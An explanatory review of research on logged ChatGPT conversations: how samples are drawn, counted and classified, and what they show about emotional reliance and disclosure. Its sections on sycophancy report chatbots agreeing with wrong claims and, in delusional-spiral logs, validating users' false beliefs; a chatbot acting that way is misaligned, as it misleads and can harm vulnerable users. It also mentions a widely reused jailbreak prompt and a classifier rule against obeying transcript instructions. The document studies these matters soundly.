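# What logged ChatGPT conversations show about how people use chatbots, rely on them and are agreed with

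## Chat logs and the terms used to study them

A chat log, or transcript, is the stored text of what a user and a chatbot wrote to each other. In recent years companies, universities and newspapers have sorted large collections of these logs, most of them from OpenAI's ChatGPT, to find out what people ask chatbots for, what they confide in them, how much some people come to depend on them, and how readily chatbots agree with users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2025, 700 million users, about a tenth of the world's adults, sent 18 billion messages a week.

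Outsiders see very few ChatGPT conversations. Unlike social media posts, they normally have no audience, and OpenAI holds the only full collection. The Washington Post's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for* makes the same contrast with social media. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors who read real conversations, with the usernames removed, and rate the replies. Their job is to improve the product rather than to describe its users.

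Surveys are a cheaper alternative to chat logs, but they record only what people say they do. People under-report embarrassing uses of a chatbot, which *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gives as one reason for collecting real histories. People also fail to notice some of the ways they use chatbots. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) asked 52 people how they used chatbots and then had a program label their exported histories. The participants had underestimated how often they asked the chatbot to judge or decide a personal matter for them, and the result often surprised them.

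Logs avoid this problem, but they record only the chat itself. When someone asks for advice about a quarrel, the log usually doesn't show whether their account was fair or whether they took the advice. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, could not tell whether people turned to ChatGPT instead of human support or alongside it, and the two call for quite different responses.

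### How a chatbot works and what its log contains

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a chunk of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. After "the capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again, building the reply one token at a time.

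Chatterji and colleagues describe two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers called weights. This makes it very good at guessing how a text continues, but it may continue a question with another question instead of an answer. Post-training then pushes the model towards replies that are judged to be good. Engineers give it sample answers to imitate, and they also let it produce its own answers and reward the ones that score well. For a sum, a program can check the answer. For an open-ended request, the score usually comes from a second model trained to grade replies, and human ratings, like those of OpenAI's contractors, supply a standard for what a good reply looks like. A program can't check the answer to a question such as whether someone should leave their husband, so the standard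 there is largely what raters like, and people can like replies that agree with them.

The software behind ChatGPT keeps changing. Since its launch on 30 November 2022, ChatGPT has run on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and other models. Between those releases, OpenAI has also changed the weights and the system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model with every query. A figure from 2024 therefore describes different software from a figure from 2026, even if the users had not changed.

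Users can download their own histories, and these exports give the clearest picture of what a log holds. In the exports that Karnam and colleagues collected, each message comes with its text, the time, message and conversation identifiers, and the name of the model in use. Separate files list the conversations the user shared with others and the replies the user rated. The student exports behind *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) also include a system-generated title for each conversation. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of file to recover entries from ChatGPT's memory feature, which are short notes about the user that the system keeps for later chats. They could trace each entry back to the message that triggered it.

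Chat logs lack most of the information a social scientist would ask for first. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, point out that the platform did not collect its users' gender or their previous experience with AI. Researchers who want to connect a log to a person's circumstances also have to run a survey, which has its own problems.

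### Affective use, emotional reliance and disclosure

Affective use is use in which someone seeks or expresses emotion, such as when they vent or look for comfort or company. Phang and colleagues distinguish it from an affective cue, a single moment in an exchange where emotion shapes what one side writes. Researchers can see cues in the text, but they have to infer the motive behind the whole conversation from those cues.

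Emotional reliance goes further than affective use. It means depending on a chatbot for comfort or validation, possibly to the detriment of other relationships or duties. Someone who complains to ChatGPT after one bad day at work has made affective use of it but does not rely on it. If they complain every night and have stopped calling their friends, they may well rely on it, but the logs won't show that they stopped calling unless they mention it. This is why Phang and colleagues also gave questionnaires on dependence to the participants in a month-long trial. Chat text alone can hint at reliance, but it is weak evidence of harm to relationships or duties.

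Disclosure means telling the chatbot something personal, such as a diagnosis, a conflict or an identifying detail. It overlaps only partly with affective use, since a job applicant who pastes in a CV with a home address discloses personal details without expressing any feeling. A disclosure may also come with or without a request. "I am feeling sad" only discloses, while "should I tell my employer about my depression?" also asks for personal guidance, meaning advice on what this user in particular should do. Cheng and colleagues exclude bare statements like the first from their count of requests because it is unclear from the text whether the user wanted advice. Studies also measure disclosure differently. Karnam and colleagues look for items of personal data, while Sehgal and colleagues assign a level of disclosure, so their figures do not measure quite the same thing.

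### Agreement, mirroring and sycophancy

Sycophancy is agreement, praise or validation that the facts or merits of the case do not support. Earlier definitions were narrower. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces them back to 2022, when Perez and colleagues observed that models repeat back the answer a user prefers. It attributes the now popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who call a model sycophantic when it favors answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

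When a question has a correct answer, sycophantic agreement can be distinguished exactly from genuine agreement. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compares the user's claim $c$, the model's response $y$ and the correct answer $y^*$. Agreement is genuine when the model agrees with a correct claim ($y = c = y^*$) and sycophantic when it agrees with an incorrect one ($y = c \neq y^*$). The paper puts exaggerated praise of the user in a separate category, because a model can flatter a user who is right.

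An invented exchange shows how these differ. A man writes that his sister borrowed €300 and has paid back €120, so she still owes him €200. He adds that he is hurt that she has stopped answering his messages, and that he plans to bring up the debt in his toast at her wedding.

If the chatbot replies that it is reasonable to want the rest of the money back, it agrees with him, and his account of the loan warrants that agreement. "You're hurt that she has gone quiet" is mirroring, which means reflecting the user's own words, views or tone without endorsing them. A good listener might say the same. "Yes, she owes you €200" is sycophantic agreement, since 300 minus 120 is 180. "Raising it in the toast is a brave way to set a boundary" is also sycophantic because it praises a plan that would probably spoil the wedding without getting him his €180, though arithmetic can't prove that judgment.

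A reply that only mirrors the user can still be sycophantic. "So she owes you €200 and won't even answer you" restates what the user wrote, but it treats the wrong sum as settled. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) describes a subtler version, perspective sycophancy, in which a model excessively mirrors a user's viewpoint. For example, a model might describe a news article from a liberal angle for a liberal reader without ever affirming the reader's politics. How much mirroring counts as excessive is a value judgement.

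The toast is harder to label, and also more typical, because much of the worry about sycophancy concerns advice. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that politeness, empathy and rapport take the same outward forms as sycophancy, so better detectors won't help until someone specifies where the boundary lies. Researchers have put it in different places. Phang and colleagues treat mirroring by the chatbot as one affective cue among many. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) includes "reflective summary", which is close to mirroring, among its six codes for sycophancy. Much of a high sycophancy rate under the second scheme could therefore be behaviour that the first would label as mirroring.

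Even the €200 example is harder to classify in a log than in theory. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* describes sycophancy as a model echoing the user instead of giving the answer it would otherwise have produced. A log contains only the reply the user got, so it can't show whether the model would have made the same subtraction error anyway. If it would have, the reply was an ordinary mistake rather than sycophancy.

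### Messages, conversations and users

Percentages in these studies can be shares of users, conversations or messages, and the choice of unit can matter more than anything else about the study. Suppose that 95 of 100 users each have two conversations about practical tasks, with 4 messages per conversation, and the other five each have ten emotional conversations, with 40 messages per conversation. Emotional conversations then involve 5% of users but make up 21% of conversations and 72% of messages.

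| | Users | Conversations | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task use | 95 | 190 | 760 |
| Emotional use | 5 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Total | 100 | 240 | 2,760 |
| Emotional share | 5% | 21% | 72% |

So emotional use is rare, fairly common or dominant, depending on the measure, and all three figures are correct. The first is relevant to how many people might come to harm and the last to what most of the model's output is used for, so it is a mistake to substitute one for the other.

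Real usage is skewed in the same way, though less neatly. Phang and colleagues followed heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most showed any given affective cue rarely or never, while a small group showed them in a large share of their conversations. Moore and colleagues gathered logs containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of 82 messages per conversation. The median was 14, so a minority of very long conversations supplies much of the text.

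Counting by user can be done in two ways. Suppose 20 of the 95 task users had spent one of their two conversations on something emotional. The share of users who *ever* did so would rise from 5% to 25%, but averaging each person's own emotional share would give 15%. Sehgal and colleagues use this kind of average for their main comparisons, which keeps a few prolific users from dominating the results. Chatterji and colleagues mostly report shares of messages, which give prolific users more weight, though they also drew a second sample with at most six messages per user.

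Longer conversations are also more likely to be wrongly labeled as emotional, because a common rule gives a whole conversation that label if any one message in it is flagged. If a classifier (the program that assigns the labels) wrongly flags 1 message in 100, independently each time, it will wrongly flag about 4% of 4-message conversations and 33% of 40-message ones. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and ran a separate analysis to adjust for it.

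The units also vary between studies. Chatterji's team classify only the messages users send, Moore's team count messages from both sides, and Karnam's team count turns, each made up of a prompt and its reply. A conversation is whatever the user kept in a single thread, so a bad week might count as one conversation or twenty. People often return to old threads, and in the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, the average conversation spanned 16.6 hours. OpenAI counts each account as a user, though one person may have several. In WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations, a "user" is a scrambled internet address, which *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) calls a far less reliable way of identifying people than account logins.

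### From public datasets to donated histories

The first chat logs available to outsiders came from people who had agreed to publish them. ShareGPT collected conversations that users chose and shared through a browser extension. WildChat, which began gathering conversations in April 2023, gave users free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for the right to share the text. In 2024 The Washington Post's *What do people really ask chatbots?* sorted nearly 40,000 WildChat conversations by purpose. Few full chat histories were available at this stage, although *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* draws on exports that 36 undergraduates donated between October 2023 and January 2024.

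In 2025 OpenAI used classifiers to study its own chat logs. Phang's team, working with the MIT Media Lab, searched more than 3 million conversations for affective cues. In September, Chatterji's team published a study that categorised what people use ChatGPT for, based on a sample of about 1.1 million conversations. In November, The Washington Post analysed 47,000 conversations that users had shared through links and that the Internet Archive had preserved.

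Data donation, in which consenting users export their chat history and give it to researchers, grew in 2026. Karnam's team obtained the histories of 300 people, and Sehgal's team obtained 187,093 conversations from 766 people who had also answered a depression questionnaire. Cheng's team obtained labels for about 140,000 messages from 52 people. Moore's team instead sought cases of harm, and studied 19 users whose logs showed delusional spirals, long exchanges in which user and chatbot build and reinforce a false belief. Company figures still become public, sometimes through less official routes. On 1 December, Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) cited an internal OpenAI document that puts life advice at 15% of ChatGPT conversations.

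## Where the transcripts come from and whom each sample leaves out

Researchers get real chatbot conversations in five ways. A company can sample its own logs, or a research group can run a free chatbot and publish what people type into it. Users also share links to single chats, hand over their whole history for money, or come forward because they think a chatbot harmed them. Each method leaves out certain people and conversations, and careful labelling of the messages that remain can't correct for this.

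### OpenAI's own sample

Only OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's users at random. Chatterji and colleagues took about 1.1 million conversations from the consumer plans between 15 May 2024 and 26 June 2025, and picked one user message from each. This is probably the best published sample for studying what ordinary people do with ChatGPT.

It has some large holes, though. The team left out:

- users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages
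- users who gave their age as under 18
- conversations that the user had deleted, and everything from deactivated or banned accounts
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in
- the Business, Enterprise and Education plans

The direction of most of these effects is easy to guess. Leaving out business plans makes the share of work use too low. The share of private matters is probably too low as well, because people have more reason to delete a chat about an affair than one about a spreadsheet, and more reason to opt out of training if they have such chats. Leaving out under-18s removes many chats about homework and an unknown number in which teenagers seek companionship. The team also excluded logged-out users throughout for consistency, because OpenAI had their messages only from March 2025. The effect of that is harder to guess, though these users seem likely to ask quick factual questions.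 Only OpenAI could work out how large any of these effects is.

Because the sample takes one message per conversation, a conversation with 64 user messages counts no more than one with 4. The team reweighted the sample to match the number of messages sent each day. From their description, this corrects the mix of days but not the mix of long and short conversations. If emotional conversations run longer than practical ones, their share of all messages is higher than the published figure.

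Outsiders can check the labelling but not the sample. The paper prints most of the classifiers' instructions, and its replication package contains labels for 100,000 messages from the public WildChat dataset, but no messages from ChatGPT itself. Six of the seven authors were affiliated with OpenAI.

### A free chatbot in exchange for the text

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) published the text of users' conversations in *WildChat*. They put two free chatbots, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and one on GPT-4, on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share models and datasets. Visitors needed no account, but before typing anything they had to accept an agreement about the collection and sharing of their chats, then confirm their consent. The first release contained 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025.

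The consent process is hard to fault, but the mix of users is a problem. Users with internet addresses in the United States supplied 21.6% of the data, those in Russia 15.6% and those in China 10.0%. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that a free service without logins or the usual rate limits may have attracted people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push the model with explicit or prohibited requests. There is good evidence for the explicit requests. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity detectors, and at least one of them flagged 10.5% of user turns. Of the turns that OpenAI's detector flagged, 88.5% were sexual. One prompt designed to get around the model's restrictions appears 3,903 times, sent by 211 users.

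WildChat now looks unrepresentative of how people use chatbots, although researchers cited in The Washington Post's 2024 analysis of it considered its conversations "largely representative". *Adopt ≠ Adapt* compared WildChat with a random sample of 175,061 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. By the end of the periods studied, simple factual lookups made up 49.2% of requests to Copilot but 16.6% in WildChat, while text generation made up 11.6% and 55.3%. Some of that gap must exist because Copilot sits beside a search engine, which attracts lookups. But WildChat's users also resembled Copilot's heaviest users more than its occasional ones. Much of the later WildChat traffic was also huge numbers of prompts built on identical templates, for jobs such as translation, rather than conversation. To avoid most of these prompts, the study used no WildChat data from September 2024 onwards.

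WildChat is also poorly suited to studying how one person's use changes over time. Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of its 2.6 million users had only one conversation, and that just 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. WildChat conversations average 1.7 turns, compared with 6.0 in the histories that Karnam's team collected from ChatGPT itself. Users who have just agreed twice to publication are also unlikely to start with something as private as their marriage. WildChat therefore probably contains too little private disclosure, far too little long-term reliance, and too much sexual content and bulk text generation. Its great advantage is that anyone can download it and repeat the analysis.

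A newer project, *ThoughtTrace* (2026), recruits participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and has them use the researchers' own chat platform. Participants again consent explicitly. But the researchers tell them the study takes about 20 minutes, and someone chatting for pay has less reason to bring up a real crisis.

### Chats that users shared by link

ChatGPT users can create a shared link that lets other people read one of their conversations. The Internet Archive, a non-profit that keeps copies of web pages, has saved many of these conversations. For its 2025 study, The Washington Post downloaded 93,268 archived conversations from a list compiled by Henk van Ess, an expert in online research. It kept the roughly 47,000 that were mainly in English and dated from June 2024 to August 2025.

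The Post's staff sorted a random 500 of these by topic and gave a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points. That number comes from a standard formula. For a sample of 500, the 95% margin is largest when a category covers half of the chats, so that the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500}} = 0.0438$$

The 500 came from a finite pile of 47,000, which makes the estimate very slightly more precise:

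$$0.0438 \times \sqrt{\frac{47{,}000-500}{47{,}000-1}} = 0.0436$$

For a category near 10%, the same method gives a margin of about 2.6 points. But the margin covers only how far the 500 chats may differ by chance from the 47,000 they came from. If the staff had read all 47,000, the margin would have been zero, but they still wouldn't have known how those chats differ from the billions that nobody shared.

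That difference could easily be larger than 4 points. Imagine 10,000 ChatGPT conversations, of which 500 (5%) are emotional. People share 1 in 100 of the ordinary ones, which makes 95, and 3 in 100 of the emotional ones, which makes 15. Emotional chats are then 15 of the 110 shared chats, or 13.6%. In general, if a kind of chat has true share $p$ and people share it $r$ times as often as other chats, its share among the links is

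$$\frac{rp}{rp + (1-p)}$$

The formula can also estimate the true share of a type of chat from its share in the sample. Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* (2025) reports that about 10% of the Post's chats involved emotions, role-play or a search for social contact. The true share is 3.6% if people share such chats three times as readily as others, and 25% if they share them a third as readily. Nobody has measured $r$, so the Post's 10% is compatible with emotional use being rare or very common.

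Shared links could be biased in either direction. People rarely share routine requests, such as one for a pancake recipe, so the links probably contain too many chats that were funny, useful or alarming. But people also keep embarrassing chats to themselves. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used the Internet Archive to gather 142,808 shared conversations from five chatbots, including 102,740 from ChatGPT. OpenAI's toxicity detector flagged 2.9% of user turns in their collection, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. They take this as a sign of self-selection, since people probably share chats they consider appropriate or valuable. Differences in who used WildChat also explain some of the gap.

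Outsiders can do more with this route than with OpenAI's sample. Yan and colleagues have released their collection, ShareChat, for non-commercial research, so anyone can try the Post's questions on chats from the same source. They could also include more languages. Only 61.8% of ShareChat's conversations are in English. Another 18.0% are in Japanese, and the Post's language filter would have removed all of those.

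One study, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), ran the same classifier on shared links, collected in ShareChat, and on WildChat. It measured how often users questioned or disputed an answer that made a checkable claim. They did so in 30.3% of such exchanges in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. The two collections differ in their models, their interfaces and how they recruited users, so we can't tell which of these produced the gap. Still, a five-point difference is a reason for caution when comparing figures from transcripts collected in different ways.

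### What people agreed to when they made a link

Someone who makes a link to a chat has agreed to let somebody read it, but it is much less clear that they have agreed to make it public. Yan and colleagues describe the chats as "voluntarily generated and shared" by users, but the Post, according to Slashdot, acknowledged that some people may not have known their conversations would be publicly preserved.

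An episode from the summer of 2025 suggests that misunderstandings about sharing were common. The Keyword's *OpenAI removes an option that lets ChatGPT chats appear in Google search* reports that users who chose to share a chat saw a small checkbox to make it discoverable, with an inconspicuous line underneath explaining that the chat could then appear in web searches. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 public ChatGPT conversations by searching Google. The chats didn't identify anyone directly, but Fortune (2025) noted that several contained details that could help a reader work out who the user was.

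On 31 July 2025 OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option. Stuckey called it a short-lived experiment that had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". OpenAI also began working with search engines to remove chats they had already indexed.

Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills "short-lived experiment" where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) stressed that the feature was opt-in, since users had to pick a chat and then tick the box. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, thought that many people had still exposed their chats by accident, and took this as evidence that privacy settings are hard to design. Both seem right, since ticking a box doesn't reliably show that someone understood the words next to it.

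OpenAI's change dealt with search engines, but the Internet Archive keeps its own copies, and the checkbox didn't mention archives. The Post published its analysis of the archived chats more than three months after the option disappeared.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, that information flows appropriately when it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, helps explain what is uncomfortable about this. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) applies the idea to chat histories that people donate, but it fits shared links even better. A woman who sends her sister a link to a chat about their mother's diagnosis is following the norms between sisters. A newspaper reporter who reads the same chat breaks those norms, even though the page is technically public.

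The misunderstanding may also have made the data more useful, because people who thought only a friend would look had less reason to hold back. The Post's chats contain hundreds of email addresses and dozens of phone numbers, which suggests that many sharers didn't expect the public to read their chats. If everyone had understood the feature, the shared conversations would probably have been blander and less typical.

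### Donated histories

Data donation avoids most of these consent problems. It also gives outsiders a person's whole history from the real product, which links and free chatbots can't. Most of the conversations took place before the donor had heard of the study, so awareness of being watched can't have shaped them much.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the largest set of donated conversations discussed here for *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*. They recruited donors through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. A script on each donor's computer removed names and contact details before the upload. The table compares their sample with two others.

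| | Karnam and colleagues | Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Sehgal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | 300 | 1,252 | 766 |
| Conversations | 138,231 | 202,590 | 187,093 |
| Mean per donor | 461 | 162 | 244 |
| Countries | US, Germany, Italy, Spain, France | India, Brazil, Nigeria, Pakistan | US, UK, Canada |
| Recruited through | Prolific | Clickworker | Prolific |

The difference in conversations per donor is partly due to the entry rules. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which makes sense for a study of change over time. But the median donor in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample had 60 conversations, so more than half of those donors would not have qualified. Karnam's sample therefore consists of established users, and its figures are likely to overstate anything that grows with use, possibly including disclosure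 and companionship.

The donors also don't represent ChatGPT users in general. Men made up 61% of Karnam's sample and 66% of Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's, but Chatterji and colleagues estimate that by June 2025, 48% of active ChatGPT users had typically masculine first names. Only four of Karnam's 300 donors were 65 or over. Nearly all donors in these samples do paid tasks online, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that theirs are less likely than adults in general to hold salaried office jobs. They expect this to reduce the share of use that is for work, and to shift that work towards CVs, job applications and messages to clients.

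Most people who could donate their ChatGPT history don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) gives unusually full numbers for a study run in winter 2026. Of 2,884 participants, all established ChatGPT users, 767 (27%) finished the study and donated their history. The researchers later followed up with those 767 and obtained usable records from 425.

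Only one of these studies directly tested how people who donate their chats differ from those who refuse. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and then asked them to donate their chats. In the survey, the 237 who donated reported more self-disclosure to the chatbot and lower well-being than those who refused, and were more often single. They also used the chatbot less intensively, which complicates the comparison. If ChatGPT donors differ from non-donors in the same way, the missing 73% confide less in the chatbot than donors do, and donated histories overstate distress. That may well not hold, since people go to Character.AI for company and to ChatGPT mostly for other things.

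The same study tried to correct for the difference with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating from their survey answers, then uses that estimate to adjust the results from people who did donate. This can work only if a study has some information about the people who declined, such as their survey answers.

Donors can withhold parts of their chat histories, which protects their privacy but makes the data less complete. *The Rise of AI Companions* let people redact sensitive passages before submitting, and anyone can delete a chat from ChatGPT before exporting. Donors may have less control afterwards. The consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* stated that the researchers could not delete a history on request, because they kept no record of whose it was. Donors also can't consent on behalf of other people who appear in their chats, such as an ex-husband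 or a colleague.

Some donated chat histories reach academics through a company. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from Measure Protocol, a commercial data provider that pays people to opt in.

Donated histories are hard for other researchers to check, for good reasons. Karnam and colleagues have published their code, but they keep the histories on secure servers, don't share them with third parties and have promised to delete them within three years of the project's end. Another team that doubted their results would have to recruit its own donors, which is expensive but possible. Outsiders have no way to reproduce OpenAI's random sample.

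### Logs from people who report harm

Random samples are of little use for studying rare harms. If one user in 10,000 develops a delusion with a chatbot's help, a sample of 766 donors will most likely contain none, so Moore and colleagues looked for cases. Between September 2025 and January 2026 they ran a survey that invited people to upload their logs, and advertised it on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, which removed identifying details first. Relatives supplied some of the material, and one of the users had died by suicide.

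The team reached its sample of 19 users by excluding eight logs in languages other than English, logs that were hard to parse, such as image files, and logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The last exclusion is reasonable for a study of how delusional conversations unfold, but it means every log contains delusions. The sample therefore can't show how common delusions are among ChatGPT users, or even among people who say a chatbot harmed them.

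The sample leaves out people who still believe what the chatbot told them, since they have no reason to join a support group, and people who had similar conversations but weren't troubled by them, since they have no reason to answer the survey. Their absence matters because the study has no comparison group. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbot's messages, but the figure would mean something quite different if equally long and personal chats that ended well showed the same rate. With an average of about 20,600 messages per person, a few very prolific users could also dominate the percentages.

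These cases are better documented than most chat logs. Journalists had investigated the real-life events behind some of them, and interviews with many of the participants supported what the logs contained. The team has published its coding tool and the labels it produced. This is strong evidence that such spirals happen and of what they look like from the inside.

### Who gets to check the logs

Outsiders can't examine the best sample of ChatGPT use, and the collections that anyone can download are full of unusual users or unusual chats. OpenAI also has a strong interest in finding that few people rely on ChatGPT emotionally. Moore and colleagues note that seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 accuse the company of causing harms that include dependency, delusions and suicide.

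The published figures may still be right, but outsiders can't resolve even simple puzzles about them. Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages, while the internal document that Sky TG24 cited in December puts life advice at 15% of conversations. Both could be correct, since life advice is a wider category and conversations are a different unit. Someone with access to the logs could probably settle the question quickly. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella make the same complaint about Anthropic's reports on Claude, which also give only summary statistics that outsiders can't re-analyse.

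Some academics do get access to company data, usually by working with or for the company. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses Copilot data that its lead author analysed during an internship at Microsoft Research, and three of the OpenAI researchers who wrote the Chatterji paper also had university affiliations. This brings in outside expertise, but the company still chooses the researchers and perhaps the questions.

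Outside audits are one alternative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent assessors examine leading AI companies' safety and security practices. It lists users' complaints and system logs from deployed products among the material that companies might share with them. These logs record events and operations, and need not include what anyone wrote. But an auditor with access to the complaints could learn how many people report harm to the company, which no other route offers.

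The usual objection to wider access is privacy, which is a serious concern given what people type. A method used in OpenAI's own study could address much of it. To link ChatGPT use to occupations, Chatterji and colleagues worked in a data clean room, a secure system that runs approved calculations on two parties' data without letting either see the other's records. Their partner had to approve each query and released no result for a group of fewer than 100 users. An outside researcher could submit a classifier to such a system and get back only the totals. They would still have to trust OpenAI to draw the sample honestly, though an auditor could verify this.

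European law may soon require OpenAI to share ChatGPT data with outside researchers. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. It is the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT search, according to Search Engine Journal. The designation requires OpenAI to undergo yearly independent audits and to give vetted researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, which under the act include serious harm to people's mental well-being. The law firm Slaughter and May puts the deadline for compliance at January 2027.

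On paper, this is the strongest right to ChatGPT data that outside researchers have had, but its scope is uncertain. The user count covers ChatGPT search, and the Commission has classified the product as a search engine, so OpenAI could argue that a conversation about a divorce in which the model never searches the web falls outside the duty. Vermeulen, a director at the Brussels agency AWO, expects the designation to have further consequences and thinks OpenAI could also come under the EU's competition rules for dominant platforms. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly whether it will open conversation logs to vetted researchers.

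## How conversations are classified without people reading them

Reading OpenAI's 1.1 million sampled conversations at one a minute would take a full-time employee almost nine years, and many users would object. Researchers therefore use a language model to classify them. They write a description of each category, give the model that description with a message, and count the labels it returns. How much the counts can be trusted depends on how often the labels match those a careful human reader would choose. The match is good for whether a message is about work, but for most questions about feelings or relationships it is worse, or nobody has published a figure.

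### One message on its way through OpenAI's pipeline

Chatterji and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented message, "10 more". It first goes through Privacy Filter, a language model that OpenAI uses internally to remove identifying details. The team mentions internal checks in which the filter's decisions largely matched human judgment.

On its own, "10 more" could be a request for anything, so the pipeline attaches up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation. Here they show that the user had asked for three cultural activities to do with teenagers. The limit is ten because a single message often gives too little context, but some people keep one conversation going for months and change subjects. The pipeline also cuts every message to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words of English, because very long inputs can make the labels less consistent. If the cut removes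 the end of a message, the classifier won't see a question typed below a long pasted contract.

The text then goes to gpt-5-mini, a small model, with a prompt that OpenAI reprints in its documentation for Signals, a public series of ChatGPT usage statistics. With the work prompt, the model judges whether the last user message is likely to be part of someone's job, and it must answer with only a 1 or 0. The prompt includes two examples, "Rewrite this HR complaint", which counts as work, and "does ice reduce pimples?", which doesn't. It also prohibits following any instructions in the transcript, because the model might otherwise respond to a message like "10 more" instead of classifying it.

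Separate prompts produce the other labels. One sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing, one assigns a topic from a list of 24, and one picks a work activity from a US government list of 332. A fifth classifier, which runs on the larger gpt-5, judges whether the user seemed satisfied. It also receives the next two messages, because satisfaction shows up in what the user writes afterwards. OpenAI has not disclosed this classifier's prompt.

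The message "10 more" would probably be classified as creative ideation or how-to advice. The choice hardly matters because the team merges the 24 topics into seven groups, and both topics belong to "Practical Guidance".

The researchers see only totals, and their software doesn't display message text. For Signals, OpenAI also adds a little random noise to the counts (a technique called differential privacy) so that nobody can tell from the published figures whether a particular message was included. Based on the formula in the documentation, the noise should change a month's count by a few dozen messages at most, out of a sample of 100,000, which is far less error than mislabelling causes.

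The original sample took one message from each conversation, so it underweighted long conversations. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, Signals corrects this by sampling messages directly, and some of the published shares differ as a result. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the series to September 2026.

### What the categories leave out

Each message gets only one topic, and the prompt defines topics by what the user wants ChatGPT to do. A woman who asks ChatGPT to soften an email to her estranged father wants her text edited, so her message most likely counts as Writing and not as "relationships and personal reflection", which made up 1.9% of messages. That figure is best read as the share of messages that are about relationships and don't also ask for something else on the list.

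The "Expressing" label is too broad to measure emotion. The prompt defines it only as asking for neither information nor a task, so "thanks", "good morning" and "I can't stop crying" all qualify. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also used an "Expressing" label on their donated histories, and they treat the resulting share as a noisy upper bound.

A reviewer on the blog Thoughtful Technologist tested the published prompts with invented examples. The classifier labelled "Could you tell me how this email should look more professional?" as asking, though the reviewer would have called it doing, since the user presumably wants a better email. It also labelled a conversation entirely about work as not work when it ended with a casual remark. OpenAI labels one randomly chosen message from each conversation, so a closing "thanks" counts against work only when it is the message chosen, not every time,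 as the reviewer concluded. This still slightly lowers the measured share of work use, because people say thanks in work conversations too.

### Anthropic's Clio

A preset list of categories covers only what its writers thought of. Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying conversations with the chatbot Claude, avoids this by forming the groups after the conversations are collected.

In Clio, Claude first writes a short summary of what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Another program turns each summary into a long list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups summaries with similar numbers. Claude receives a sample from each group and writes a description and a name, such as "help with wedding speeches". Related groups are placed under broader headings. Clio drops groups that contain too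 few users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information before staff see them.

Grouping conversations this way works well for discovering unexpected uses of a chatbot, but less well for measuring how common a use is. Staff choose how many groups to form, and a different number would change which conversations are grouped together. A man who asks for a wedding speech and mentions that he no longer speaks to the groom will probably be grouped with other requests for wedding speeches rather than with conversations about estrangement. Rare problems can also disappear from the results because the privacy rule removes small groups.

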